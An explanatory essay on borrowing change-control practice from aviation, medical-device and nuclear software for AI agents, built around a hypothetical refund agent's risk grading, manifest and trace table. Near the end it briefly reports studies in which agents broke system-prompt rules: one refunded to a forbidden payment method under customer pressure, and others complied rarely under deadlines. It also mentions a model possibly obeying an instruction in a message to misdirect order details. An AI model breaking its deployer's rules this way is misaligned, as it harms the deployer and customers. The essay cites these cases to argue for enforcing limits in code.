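# Change control for AI agents: what aviation, medical device and nuclear software practice offers, and where it stops working

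## Change control in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and what an AI agent adds

Change control is the process by which an organisation proposes, assesses, tests, approves, releases and records each change to a system. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants apply it to their software because a small edit to a working program can cause a failure far from the edited line. Organisations that run AI agents now have the same problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, and other software carries them out. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes, and the provider is the company that supplies the model.

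### The basic terms, in one ordinary change

An online shop charges for delivery on orders under $50, and its marketing department wants to lower that threshold to $40. The checkout program reads the threshold from a settings file, but a second program, which calculates refunds for returned goods, has its own copy. The settings file and the two programs are configuration items, meaning parts that the shop identifies and versions because changing them can change behaviour. The baseline is the set of versions now running, which the shop tested and approved together and then froze.

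A requirement states what the system must do, precisely enough to be checked, such as "orders of $50 or more carry no delivery charge". Verification means showing that the system meets the requirement, in this case by placing test orders of $49.99 and $50.00. Traceability means recording the links between the original need, the requirement, the files that implement it and the tests that check it, so that a reader can follow them in either direction.

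Marketing files its request. An engineer follows the links from the requirement and finds the second copy of the figure in the returns program. If she had edited only the settings file, a customer who got free delivery on a $45 order would have been refunded a delivery charge when returning it. She changes both copies, reruns the tests with the new figure, and reruns other tests to confirm that nothing else changed. A colleague approves the result, the shop releases it as the new baseline, and the record shows who asked for the change, what changed and the test results.

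### Three regimes and their legal force

In aviation the central document is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes in equivalent form as ED-12C. Neither body can require anyone to use it, but aviation authorities approve an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment only when the applicant has shown that its software meets the airworthiness regulations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show this. Under the FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant may choose another way, but one who uses the circular's method must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), any alternative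 needs the agency's approval and must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

For medical devices, the standard is IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It covers development and maintenance of the software but not validation and final release of the device. The standard is formally a recommendation, and the IEC certifies nobody against it, so its influence comes from regulators. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), names IEC 62304 among the recognised standards that the agency encourages makers to consider. The FDA also authorises predetermined change control plans, under which a maker may later carry out listed changes without a new application. In the European Union, independent auditors called notified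 bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, describes the 2015 version of the standard as the state of the art there. The EU has not yet harmonised it, however, so following it does not give a maker a legal presumption of conformity.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets binding quality assurance criteria for equipment that prevents accidents or limits their consequences. It requires design changes to have controls "commensurate with those applied to the original design". Standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) supply the detail for software. IEEE 7-4.3.2 gives criteria for computers in safety systems, and IEEE 828 covers the plan by which an organisation manages its configuration items.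 The NRC endorses the 2005 edition of IEEE 828, with exceptions, in Regulatory Guide 1.169, *Configuration Management Plans for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013). Like the FAA's circular, the guide describes an acceptable method but is not compulsory. The NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in February 2026, still gives the 2013 revision as the latest.

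These regimes developed separately but require much the same work. According to the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the configuration management chapter of DO-178C covers identification, baselines and traceability, problem reporting, change control, change review, status accounting, and archive and release. IEC 62304 has clauses on identification, change control, status accounting and problem resolution. IEEE 828 adds the control of vendors and interfaces. The NRC found that IEEE 828 sets no minimum for safety software, so its guide lists nine activities that every plan should cover, including control of all design changes, control of software vendors, and audits.

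The second edition of IEC 62304 is still a draft, though readers will meet confident statements that it is already in force. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and planned to publish a second within weeks. The institute expects the final draft in 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029; the IEC forecasts October 2028. The IEC's project record for the new edition, titled *Health software*, shows a committee draft dated 29 May 2026. Vendors told their customers to expect it sooner. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) announced publication for 12 August 2026, and MedDeviceGuide also gave August. Critical Software later moved its date to late 2026 or early 2027.

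A deployer borrowing from the standard should therefore use the 2006 text as amended in 2015, since waiting for the new edition would gain little. The draft scope in BSI's *Medical device software* covers health software with AI but excludes data quality and the validation of the AI's emergent characteristics. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the AI material in the July 2026 working draft is a guidance annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

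### Effort in proportion to harm

Applying full rigour to every program would cost too much, so each regime grades software by the worst harm its failure could cause and requires more evidence at higher grades. These grades are generally called assurance levels. DO-178C has five, tied to the "failure conditions" that aircraft safety engineers use, and IEC 62304 has three.

| Grade | Worst result of a failure | What the grade adds to the one below |
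|---|---|---|
| DO-178C level E | No effect on safety | Nothing required |
| Level D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 26 objectives, including plans, high-level requirements, tests against them and configuration management |
| Level C | Major: significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 62 objectives; detailed requirements and reviewed code; tests that run every statement |
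| Level B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a small number of occupants | 69 objectives; tests that take every decision in the code both ways |
| Level A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 objectives; tests showing that each condition within a decision can alter its outcome by itself |
| IEC 62304 class A | No unacceptable risk once outside safeguards count | Planning, requirements, system testing, maintenance, configuration management, problem resolution |
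| Class B | Injury that is not serious | A documented architecture, checks on each unit, integration testing, risk controls for the software |
| Class C | Death or serious injury | A detailed design for every unit and its interfaces; separation of parts where safety depends on it |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but more of them require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must check them: 5 objectives at level C, 18 at level B and 30 at level A. The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would simplify the medical scale. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), it would in essence replace class A with one level and classes B and C with another.

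Nuclear practice sorts equipment by function. Systems "important to safety" need quality standards and lasting records of their design and testing. Those that prevent or mitigate accidents are "safety-related" and must also meet all of Appendix B and IEEE's criteria for safety systems. The NRC may apply its software guide to the rest in a form tailored to their significance. Under the guide, the seniority required to approve a change depends on how close the software is to release and how much safety depends on it.

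Change control hardly varies with the safety grade. In IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the clauses on maintenance, configuration management and problem resolution apply in full to all three classes, and the amendment extended the requirement to retest after changes to class A software, which was previously exempt. DO-178C keeps its configuration management objectives at every level from D to A and relaxes only how strictly the developer must control particular documents (its "control categories"). For a deployer, a low grade therefore justifies fewer tests and lighter review, but not unrecorded changes.

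IEC 62304 has two further rules that are useful outside medicine. First, when a maker sets the safety class, it must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. This spares makers from estimating how often a program will fail, though the Johner Institute dislikes the wording because makers tend to overlook that the assumption applies only to setting the class. Second, the maker may lower the class by adding safeguards outside the software, such as hardware, an independent program or a human procedure.

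### What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent has six components. The model is a neural network that takes in and produces text, and in most deployments it runs on the provider's computers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language. Tools are functions that the model can call, each with a written description. Retrieved documents are passages that a search finds and adds to the model's input. Memory consists of notes kept from earlier conversations. Surrounding code connects these components and enforces any limits the deployer has programmed.

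When a customer writes in, the code assembles one input from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any stored notes, the passages found by search and the customer's message. The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it produces a tool request, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply.

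Everything in that input can affect what the model produces, and most of it is not code. If a manager edits the returns policy from 30 days to 60, the agent may start refunding purchases from six weeks ago without any change to the code. A note saved on Monday can change how the agent treats the same customer on Friday. The provider can also replace the model without changing its name. Even if nothing changes, the model is normally stochastic, so it can give different outputs for the same input, because software picks each successive piece of text at random from weighted candidates.

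Aviation already has a mild form of this in parameter data, which are files that change what software does without changing its code. The FAA expects applicants without an accepted process for such data to establish one under DO-178C. A policy document or system prompt fits the description of parameter data fairly well, but the model fits it much less well. NSF's *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning* points out that a learned model's behaviour depends on its training data, its training settings and seemingly minor adjustments to how the data were prepared, and that the software used for training falls outside IEC 62304. Device makers who train their own models can at least document those things, but a deployer that rents a model usually cannot see them. Aviation's newer guidance for machine learning addresses developers of learned components rather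 than deployers of this kind.

### The refund agent

Suppose the online shop puts an agent in charge of refund requests. The agent runs on a hosted model and has four tools, which let it look up an order, pay a refund of up to $200, send an email, and hand the conversation to a person. It can also search the shop's policy documents, and it keeps notes on customers as its memory. It handles 10,000 conversations a month. Whatever the model produces, the refund tool's code allows only one refund per conversation and rejects any amount above the limit.

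On the scales above, the agent barely registers. It cannot injure anyone, so it would sit at level E in aviation and in class A at most in medicine, and no nuclear rule would touch it. IEEE 828 comes closer to the shop's concerns. In IEEE's abstract of an earlier edition, critical software includes software whose failure could cause "large financial or social losses", and a subset of the requirements may serve for the rest. The shop therefore needs a scale of its own, and three levels will do:

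- **Low:** a failure causes annoyance that staff can put right.
- **Medium:** a failure costs up to $100,000, or exposes the order details of individual customers.
- **High:** a failure costs more than that, or does harm that money cannot repair.

The dollar boundary is a business decision, and another shop would draw it elsewhere.

To grade the agent, the shop borrows the medical rule and assumes that the model fails in the worst way its tools allow. The finance team reviews refund totals every morning, so a fault could continue for about a day. At 10,000 conversations a month, or about 333 a day, a wrong $200 refund in every conversation would lose the shop about $67,000. The email tool could also send one customer's order details to another. Both harms fall in the medium level, though the financial loss is close to its upper limit. If word spread and traffic rose by half, the loss would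 reach $100,000.

Now the shop wants to raise the refund limit to $500. This changes one number in the tool's code and leaves the model and the prompt as they were. The worst day now costs about $167,000, which puts the agent in the high level, so every later change to it will need that level's heavier testing and review.

The shop could avoid this with an outside safeguard, such as a $60,000 daily cap on the agent's refunds, enforced by the payment system. The worst day then costs $60,000 at either limit, so the agent stays at medium. Under IEC's rule, however, software that implements a safeguard takes its class from the risk the safeguard controls, so the few lines of code that enforce the cap belong in the high level. They are ordinary deterministic code and much easier to test than the model.

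## Listing the parts of an agent and freezing a baseline

A team cannot control changes to parts it has not listed. Engineers call making this list configuration identification. The team chooses which items to track, gives every version an identifier it never reuses, and records which versions belong together. It then freezes the set as a baseline. Someone later compares what is running with what the team approved, in a separate audit.

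Choosing the items takes judgement, and the usual mistake is to list only the source code. Medical Device HQ's *The IEC 62304 standard and configuration management*, by a member of the standard's project team, counts "basically any piece of information needed to create your deliverable" as an item, including compiler settings and build files.

### What the older standards require

Section 7 of DO-178C, *Software Configuration Management Process*, requires an unambiguous label for every configuration item, each version of it, and the combinations of items that make up a product. Any change to an item must change its label. According to *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, engineers may develop a document informally until it enters a baseline. After that nobody edits it, and a correction produces a new revision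 for a later baseline. The items within a baseline must be consistent with one another.

Aviation controls some items more strictly than others. DO-178C assigns each kind of item to one of two control categories, depending on the software's level. Category 1 requires all thirteen activities in the standard's table. Category 2 requires six of them: identifying the item, giving it a new identifier at each change, linking it to what it came from, protecting it against unauthorised edits, and following rules for retrieving and retaining it. Category 2 omits baselines, problem reports, change tracking, change review, status accounting, formal release, and the rules on storage media and copying. A category 2 item is therefore still under version control, but the developer skips most of the work of approving changes to it.

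The standard also requires two index documents. The Software Configuration Index defines the product's baseline. According to the FAA's guide to the 2011 revision, it also holds the build instructions, the procedure for loading the software and an explicit entry for each parameter data file. The Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index lists the tools that the developer used to write, build, test and load the software. The same design can produce a different program if a code generator runs with different options, so without a record of the tools, an investigator might be unable to rebuild the program that failed.

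Parameter data files get nearly the same treatment as code. The requirements must describe how the software uses the file, the file's structure, and each element's attributes and, where applicable, value. The 2011 revision added an objective that the file be correct and complete. A developer who meets certain conditions may verify the file separately from the program, but then needs a way to tell when a change to the file requires retesting or modifying the program. The developer must also be able to regenerate the file from the archive.

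OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* lists the same duties under clause 8 of IEC 62304. The maker must identify its configuration items and its SOUP, and document the configuration of the whole system. SOUP stands for "software of unknown provenance", a component that was not developed under the standard or that lacks adequate development records. The maker must then approve, implement, verify and trace each change, and record the status of every item. For every safety class, it must also document and archive released versions. In classes B and C it must record how the released software was created, which is the nearest medical counterpart to aviation's index of tools.

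Quessada-Vial's *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) finds four functions common to IEEE 828 and related standards: identification, change control, status accounting, and verification and audit. NASA's *SWE-082*, a handbook page that draws on the 2012 edition of IEEE 828, adds that each item or class of items should have an owner who approves changes to it, and that the people who make changes should not authorise them. It allows one person to do the work of a change board on a small project, provided that somebody else also reviews the high-risk changes. A shop with one agent counts as a small project.

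### Two failures in data that looked harmless

CrowdStrike's security software, which it calls a sensor, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. The company tests each sensor release at length. Between releases it sends out small files of patterns for the sensor to look for, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes as "configuration data", not code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

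The fault dated from February, when the company introduced a new type of pattern. The file that defined the type gave it 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The company's twelve automated test cases also used the wildcard. The July file was the first with a real criterion in that field. A validation program passed the file because it had also been written for 21 inputs. The sensors then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

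The step that failed was recording how the parts fit together. The definitions and the code specified different numbers of inputs, and no check compared them. Better labels on the files would not have prevented this. The testing for Microsoft's certification had a related gap. It covered each sensor release with the pattern files current on that date, so the next file created a combination the certification did not cover. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of inputs when it builds the sensor and another when the sensor runs. It also tests every new set of patterns, releases them in stages, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. DO-178C's rules on parameter data already call for a specified structure and for verification of the file itself.

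An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on a test flight on 9 May 2015, killing four of the six crew. Its engine-control program was sound, but data the program needed were missing. Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators* reports that, according to the flight recorder, three of the four engines stopped responding normally to the power levers after lift-off, while all other systems worked. AIN (2015) reported that Airbus attributed the accident to incorrect installation of engine-control software during production. The company found no similar fault on the aircraft it had already delivered. Its strategy chief told a German newspaper that there had been a "serious final assembly quality problem", which Fortune (2015) contrasted with a software bug.

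*Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) is a Reuters report on extracts from the confidential Spanish military investigation. A first attempt to install the software failed and wiped data that three of the engines needed, and the later upload did not restore it. The pilots had no warning until the engines failed. In October 2014, the engine makers had told Airbus and EASA that installation errors could cause the loss of engine data and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. The investigators judged the response insufficient. They also found that Airbus and the engine makers disagreed about who was responsible for installing the software.

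Based on this case, a deployer can take two precautions. Every data file should have one named owner, and the program should check at start-up that each file is present and is the approved version, and stop if any is not. The start-up check matters more for an agent than for most programs, because if the refund agent's policy search fails to load, the model will probably still produce fluent answers about returns, based on whatever its training data contained about other shops.

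### What the shop can pin

Pinning an item means fixing it at a named version, so that it cannot change without a new baseline. Most of an agent is text and settings files, which the shop can pin completely with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash. The parts that other companies run and the parts that change during use are harder to pin.

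The shop can pin little more than the hosted model's name. Providers commonly offer both model snapshots, which have fixed identifiers, and aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version. The manifest should list the snapshot's full identifier. The shop has no copy of the model to compare with the one being served. It also cannot see the provider's serving software or any filters and instructions the provider adds, and it cannot keep the snapshot once the provider retires it. It can log the model name returned with each response and raise an alarm if that name differs from the approved one.

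The sampling settings control how software picks each piece of text from the model's weighted candidates. Raising the best-known setting, temperature, makes unlikely choices more frequent. The shop should write out every setting, including those it leaves at the default, because a provider can change a default. Some hosted models do not accept a temperature, and the manifest should record that too. The settings fix only how likely each choice is, so identical settings can still produce different answers.

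The system prompt is a text file and easy to pin. If code inserts the date or the customer's name, the shop pins both the template and that code. Tool descriptions also need to be pinned because they are part of the model's input and affect which tool it selects. They look like documentation, so a developer may tidy one up without thinking of it as a change. Permissions are a separate item and determine what the agent's account may do in, for example, the payment system. They are often set on an administrator's settings page, so hashing the shop's own files won't reveal an edit. The shop has to export the permissions regularly and compare them with the baseline.

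An external tool server is a program that offers tools to agents over a network, often through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Another organisation usually runs it. The agent's code typically fetches the tool descriptions from the server, so the server's operator can change the model's input without the shop releasing anything. The shop can store an approved copy of the descriptions and make its code reject any others, but it cannot stop the operator from changing the program behind them. Suppose the refund agent's order look-up runs on such a server, operated by the company that hosts the shop's order system.

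The policy search has several parts that must match. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The retrieval index stores these lists for all the shop's policy documents. When a customer asks a question, the embedding model converts it into numbers too, and the search returns the passages with the closest lists. Numbers from different embedding models generally can't be compared, so the shop must rebuild the whole index after switching models. If somebody upgrades the model but keeps the old index, each part will appear to work, but the search will return the wrong passages. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values was much the same fault, except that it caused a crash. The manifest should therefore list the documents, the embedding model and the index as a matched set. If the shop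 runs an openly available embedding model on its own computers, it can hash and archive the model. A hosted model has the limits already described.

The agent's memory changes during use, so a baseline cannot fix its contents. DO-178C covers a similar case, "user-modifiable software", which users may alter within set bounds. The product baseline leaves out the part users can alter but includes the components that protect the rest of the system from it. The shop can likewise put in its baseline the rules on what a note may contain, how long it may be and which conversations may use it. Each note needs a number and a date, so the shop can later establish what the memory held when the agent paid a given refund.

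Filters are programs that block certain messages going into or out of the agent. The shop can pin its own rules and thresholds, but a filter built on a hosted model is no easier to pin than the agent's model.

The test set and the grading model belong in the manifest because they determine which changes pass, even though neither is used to serve customers. A grading model is a second language model that marks the agent's answers. If the provider replaces it, the agent's scores may rise or fall even if the agent hasn't changed. In aviation's terms, the test set and grading model are verification tools, and they go in the second index. The shop should pin the grading model's snapshot, settings and instructions as it does the agent's, though the same gaps will remain.

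### The refund agent's manifest

The table shows the agent's first baseline. The refund limit is still $200, and the shop has installed the $60,000 daily cap. All version numbers are invented, and the categories come from DO-178C. The last column lists the check for each item. The shop also runs the whole test set on the assembled agent before approving a baseline.

| Item | Version | Owner | Category | Method of verification |
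|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of 15 September 2026 | Engineering | 1 | Model name in every response matches this entry |
| Sampling settings | File v3, no defaults left blank | Engineering | 1 | Logged requests match the file |
| System prompt | v22, with hash | Customer service | 1 | Review by a second person; hash at start-up |
| Tool code and descriptions | v9, with hash | Engineering | 1 | Unit tests; hash at start-up |
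| Refund limit and tool permissions | $200; permissions v4 | Finance | 1 | Test refunds of $200.00 and $200.01; weekly export of permissions |
| Daily refund cap | $60,000; payment rule v2 | Finance | 1 | Test refunds just below and just above the cap |
| Order look-up server | Descriptions approved 20 November 2026 | Engineering | 1 | Live descriptions match the copy; daily look-up of known test orders |
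| Policy documents | Set v31, with hash | Customer service | 1 | Review by a second person |
| Embedding model and index | Model v2; index built from set v31 | Engineering | 1 | Fixed questions return the expected passages |
| Memory rules | v4, with hash | Engineering | 1 | Code rejects forbidden and overlong notes |
| Memory contents | Numbered notes; nightly copy | Customer service | 2 | Weekly reading of a sample |
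| Filters | Rules v6, with hash | Security | 1 | Sample messages that should pass and that should not |
| Surrounding code and libraries | Release 1.8, with exact library versions | Engineering | 1 | Unit tests; rebuild from the archive |
| Test set | v12, with hash | Quality | 1 | Second person confirms each expected result |
| Grading model | Snapshot of 1 August 2026; instructions v5 | Quality | 1 | Marks agree with human marks on a fixed sample |
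| Test results and conversation logs | Baseline number on each record | Quality | 2 | Trial retrieval every quarter |

Only two of the sixteen items, the logs and the memory contents, are in the lighter category. The logs are there because they record behaviour and do not cause it. Memory contents are a compromise, since a note can affect a refund, but nobody can hold a change review for every note the agent saves. The lighter category still keeps each note identified, retrievable and protected from unauthorised edits, and the rules that limit what notes can do are in the stricter category.

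Putting nearly everything in category 1 creates extra work. When someone in customer service corrects a spelling mistake in a policy document, the shop has a new document set, a rebuilt index and a new baseline. Some organisations would avoid this work by putting documents and prompts in category 2 as "just text", which would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake of sorting items by file type instead of by whether they can change behaviour. The shop can save effort more safely by automating the rebuild and the hashes, and by matching the amount of testing to the size of the change.

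Reproducibility is the one respect in which the manifest still falls short of the aviation standard. Under DO-178C, the developer should be able to reproduce the approved software from its archive for as long as the equipment is in service. The shop can do this for its own files, but it holds only an identifier or a description for the model, the grading model and the order look-up server. If their operators withdraw them, the shop cannot reproduce the old baseline.

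### A formal model for agents, and the tools on sale

Quessada-Vial, of the consultancy PwC, proposes a more formal version of such a manifest. In ACM, every part of an agent is a configuration item with a type, such as prompt, tool, model or policy. An item keeps one identity throughout its life, while each revision is immutable and has its own identifier and hash. A release baseline may refer only to exact revisions, not to "the current prompt".

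ACM also keeps the configuration strictly separate from the run. A run is one execution of a baseline, and its record identifies the exact revisions used but can never change them. If runs could change the configuration, two identical agents would soon have different configuration records just because their models gave different answers. The shop can apply this idea without adopting the rest of ACM if it puts the baseline number on every conversation log from its refund agent. When a customer disputes a refund, the shop can then find the prompt, policy set and model name that were in force.

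Quessada-Vial compared five platforms for managing and monitoring language model applications: LangSmith, Langfuse, Helicone, Braintrust and PromptLayer. All five version prompts and record traces of what an application did. None has a built-in immutable baseline of the whole configuration or a built-in model of how its parts depend on one another. The comparison somewhat favors ACM, because several of the eight capabilities that all five lack come close to describing ACM itself. Baselines, however, are an ordinary requirement of the older standards. A deployer that relies on one of these platforms will have good prompt histories but will still need to keep the manifest somewhere else, for instance in its code repository.

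The evidence for ACM is thin. Quessada-Vial wrote 27 scenarios, such as a missing dependency or an invalid change of status, and ran each on three frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All 27 gave the expected results on all three. But the expected results came from the same study as the model, and two scenarios initially exposed inconsistencies that led to revisions during testing. The paper presents the results as evidence that the software conforms to its specification, not as independent validation. Nine more cases tested how ACM works out which items a change affects, on a configuration of eleven items, fewer than in the refund agent's manifest. No company used ACM in production for the study, and the paper lists long-term memory and protocols such as MCP, two of the parts that a deployer finds hardest to pin, as not yet covered.

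An automatically generated manifest can have gaps, so somebody who knows the agent should check it. LangGraph exposes an agent's structure directly, but in CrewAI part of the structure is determined only while the agent runs. ACM's software could not extract that part and had to be given it separately.

Bills of materials are another source of ready-made lists. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a program, mainly its libraries and their versions. It is most useful when somebody announces a flaw in a library and an organisation needs to know which of its programs include that library. The common formats SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for models and datasets, and people often call a list that includes these an AI bill of materials. An organisation with fifty agents could use such a list to see which of them depend on a model that is about to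 be retired.

The format covers too little for change control. Quessada-Vial objects that bills of materials and related records describe packages, build processes and datasets, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, tools and policies and on how these connect. A deployer can enter the name of a hosted model, but usually not its training data or training settings, because the provider has not disclosed them. Listing a component also does not establish that anyone approved it or tested it with the others. The refund agent's shop could sensibly generate a bill of materials for the surrounding code and libraries, where the format works well, and attach it to that line of the manifest.

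## Writing requirements and tracing them to tests

A baseline records which versions make up an agent, but not why each part is there or how anyone knows it does its job. The aviation, medical device and nuclear industries keep that information in a trace, a chain of recorded links from needs to tests.

### Aviation's chain from requirement to code

At level A of DO-178C, the trace runs through system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements, source code and tests. A hypothetical cockpit warning shows what each step contains.

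| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft warns the crew when it is near the ground with its landing gear up |
| High-level requirement | The software sounds the warning within one second when the height is below 800 feet and the gear is not down |
| Low-level requirement | Ten times a second, a function compares the measured height with 800 feet; it turns the warning on after three low readings in a row |
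| Source code | The lines that read the height, count the low readings and turn the warning on |
| Tests | Heights of 799, 800 and 801 feet, with the gear up and down; two low readings followed by a high one |

Engineers trace each requirement forward to confirm that somebody implemented and tested it, and trace each line of code back to a requirement to confirm that it has a reason to exist. At level A, they must also account for any instructions the compiler adds that don't correspond to a line of source code. Level D has no low-level requirements to trace.

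The rule about three readings has no parent, because the system requirement does not mention it. A software engineer added it so that one bad reading would not set off the alarm. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The developer has to justify it and pass the requirement to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft, because they may see a danger that the programmer could not. Here, a height sensor with a loose connection might never give three low readings in a row, so the warning would never sound. NASA's *SWE-052*, a handbook page on two-way traceability, also tells projects to justify any requirement without a parent. Its example is a rule for how two programs exchange data, which exists only because the designers split the software in two.

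Code that doesn't trace to any requirement is called extraneous code, and a certification reviewer will record it as a finding even if it works. Engineers write their tests from the requirements, so nobody has tested this code or considered what it might do in flight. They usually discover it by running all the tests and looking for lines that never ran. A line may not have run because a test or a requirement is missing. It may also be leftover code that should be removed, or part of a feature that the developer deliberately switched off, in which case the developer must show that it stays off.

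Keeping all these links up to date is tedious. *CertiA360* (Dantas Macedo, Fernandes and Ferreira Ribeiro, 2025) describes manual tracing as labour-intensive and error-prone, and presents a proof-of-concept tool that maps every item a change request affects. A deployer with one agent can manage with a spreadsheet if one named person maintains it, and can leave out some links. For one of its less critical classes of software, NASA drops the links to design and code but keeps those from requirements to hazards, tests and known defects. That is about the right amount of tracing for a refund agent.

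### Starting from the harm

IEC 62304 adds a second trace for software in classes B and C. It starts from a hazardous situation, meaning one in which somebody is exposed to harm. The maker links that situation to the part of the software involved, then to the specific cause within that part, then to the measure that controls the risk, and then to the evidence that the measure works.

Suppose an infusion pump could give a patient ten times the intended dose. The part involved is the screen where a nurse enters the dose, and the cause is that the program ignores a decimal comma and reads "2,5" as 25. As a control, the pump rejects any dose above a stored maximum for that drug. A tester verifies the control by entering doses just below and just above the maximum. When looking for causes, the maker must consider incomplete requirements, defects, hardware failures, foreseeable misuse and unexpected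 results from software of unknown provenance (SOUP). For a deployer that rents its model, unexpected results from SOUP include anything the model might produce.

The medical trace reveals requirements that the aviation trace could miss. If the shop started only from its agent's purpose, it would write requirements about answering customers and paying refunds. Starting from harm, it also asks how one customer might see another's order details. This could happen through the email tool if the model fills in the wrong address, perhaps following an instruction in a message.

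### The refund agent's trace table

The shop's first requirement is "never refund above $200 without a person". The refund tool applies this limit to each payment and allows one payment per conversation, so a customer with a $400 order could get $200 today and another $200 in a new conversation tomorrow. The tool would correctly reject a test refund of $200.01, so that test would not reveal the gap. The shop therefore rewrites the requirement to cover the total refunded on an order and adds that check to the tool, whose code becomes v10 in the next baseline.

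| No. | Need or hazard | Requirement | Implemented in | What enforces it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Large wrong refunds | The agent refunds at most $200 in total on one order; a person handles anything more | Refund tool | Code | Refunds of $200.00 and $200.01; a second refund that takes an order over $200 |
| R2 | None (derived) | The agent pays one refund per conversation | Refund tool | Code | A second refund request in the same conversation |
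| R3 | Exposed order details | Order details go only to the customer who placed the order | System prompt | The model's compliance | Conversations that ask for details to go to another address |
| R4 | Refunds outside the shop's policy | The agent refunds only returns that the policy allows | System prompt, policy documents | The model's compliance | Orders 29, 30 and 31 days old; faulty goods |
| R5 | Wrong answers when a tool fails | If the order look-up or policy search fails, the agent pays nothing and hands over to a person | System prompt | The model's compliance | **None** |
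| – | **None** | "Always offer store credit before a refund" | System prompt | The model's compliance | None |

R2 is a derived requirement. The engineers added it so that an agent stuck in a loop could not keep paying. Finance and customer service should still see it, because it requires a customer returning two orders to start a second conversation.

R5 has no test because the order look-up and policy search never fail in the shop's test environment. The problem extends beyond R5, since every test in the set assumes that all the tools work. The shop needs a test version of each tool that returns errors on demand. An engineer looking at the row may also notice that ordinary code can detect a failed look-up and hand the conversation over without relying on the model.

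The last row is an orphan, an instruction with no requirement behind it. Nobody in customer service remembers why it is there, but the prompt's history shows that a former manager added it for a January sale. If the shop still wants the instruction, it should write down the reason and a test. If not, it should delete the instruction and treat the deletion as a change, since the agent will behave differently afterwards. An orphan does more damage in a prompt than in a program, because a leftover line of code may never run, while this sentence is part of the model's input in every conversation. It could lead the agent to push credit on customers who are entitled to a refund.

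### Code or prompt

The tool rejects any payment that breaks R1 or R2, so those requirements hold regardless of what the model outputs. R3 to R5 are met only when the model follows the prompt.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a retail agent with a rule very close to the shop's own. Its system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule. When the researchers made the rule a precondition of the refund tool, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a rule that the agent had to offer an extension and then a 50% service credit before paying a refund. Under three set-ups with the same policy text, the agents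 took the credit step in 20, 14 and 20 of 30 trials. The researchers also built a version in which code blocks the refund until the earlier steps have happened.

Compliance also depends heavily on the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared twelve models under identical conditions and found a spread of 46 percentage points in their compliance rates. When the system prompt contained no mandate and the models faced a deadline, none of the twelve complied more than 9% of the time. If the shop changes models, its old results for R3 to R5 are therefore weak evidence of how the new model will behave, but the checks behind R1 and R2 work as before.

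Hard limits do not necessarily make an agent less useful. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that in runs where its enforcement software blocked at least one action, compliance improved and the agents' success at their tasks held up.

To decide where a requirement belongs, the shop can ask how often it could tolerate a failure. If the agent broke R4 in one conversation out of 200, it would make 50 wrong refunds a month, costing at most $10,000. The shop might accept that. Breaking R3 at the same rate would expose 50 customers' details a month, which the shop could not accept, so R3 has to move into code. The email tool can take an order number instead of an address and look up the address itself. The surrounding code can also discard any order that does not belong to the signed-in customer, so the model never receives anyone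 else's details.

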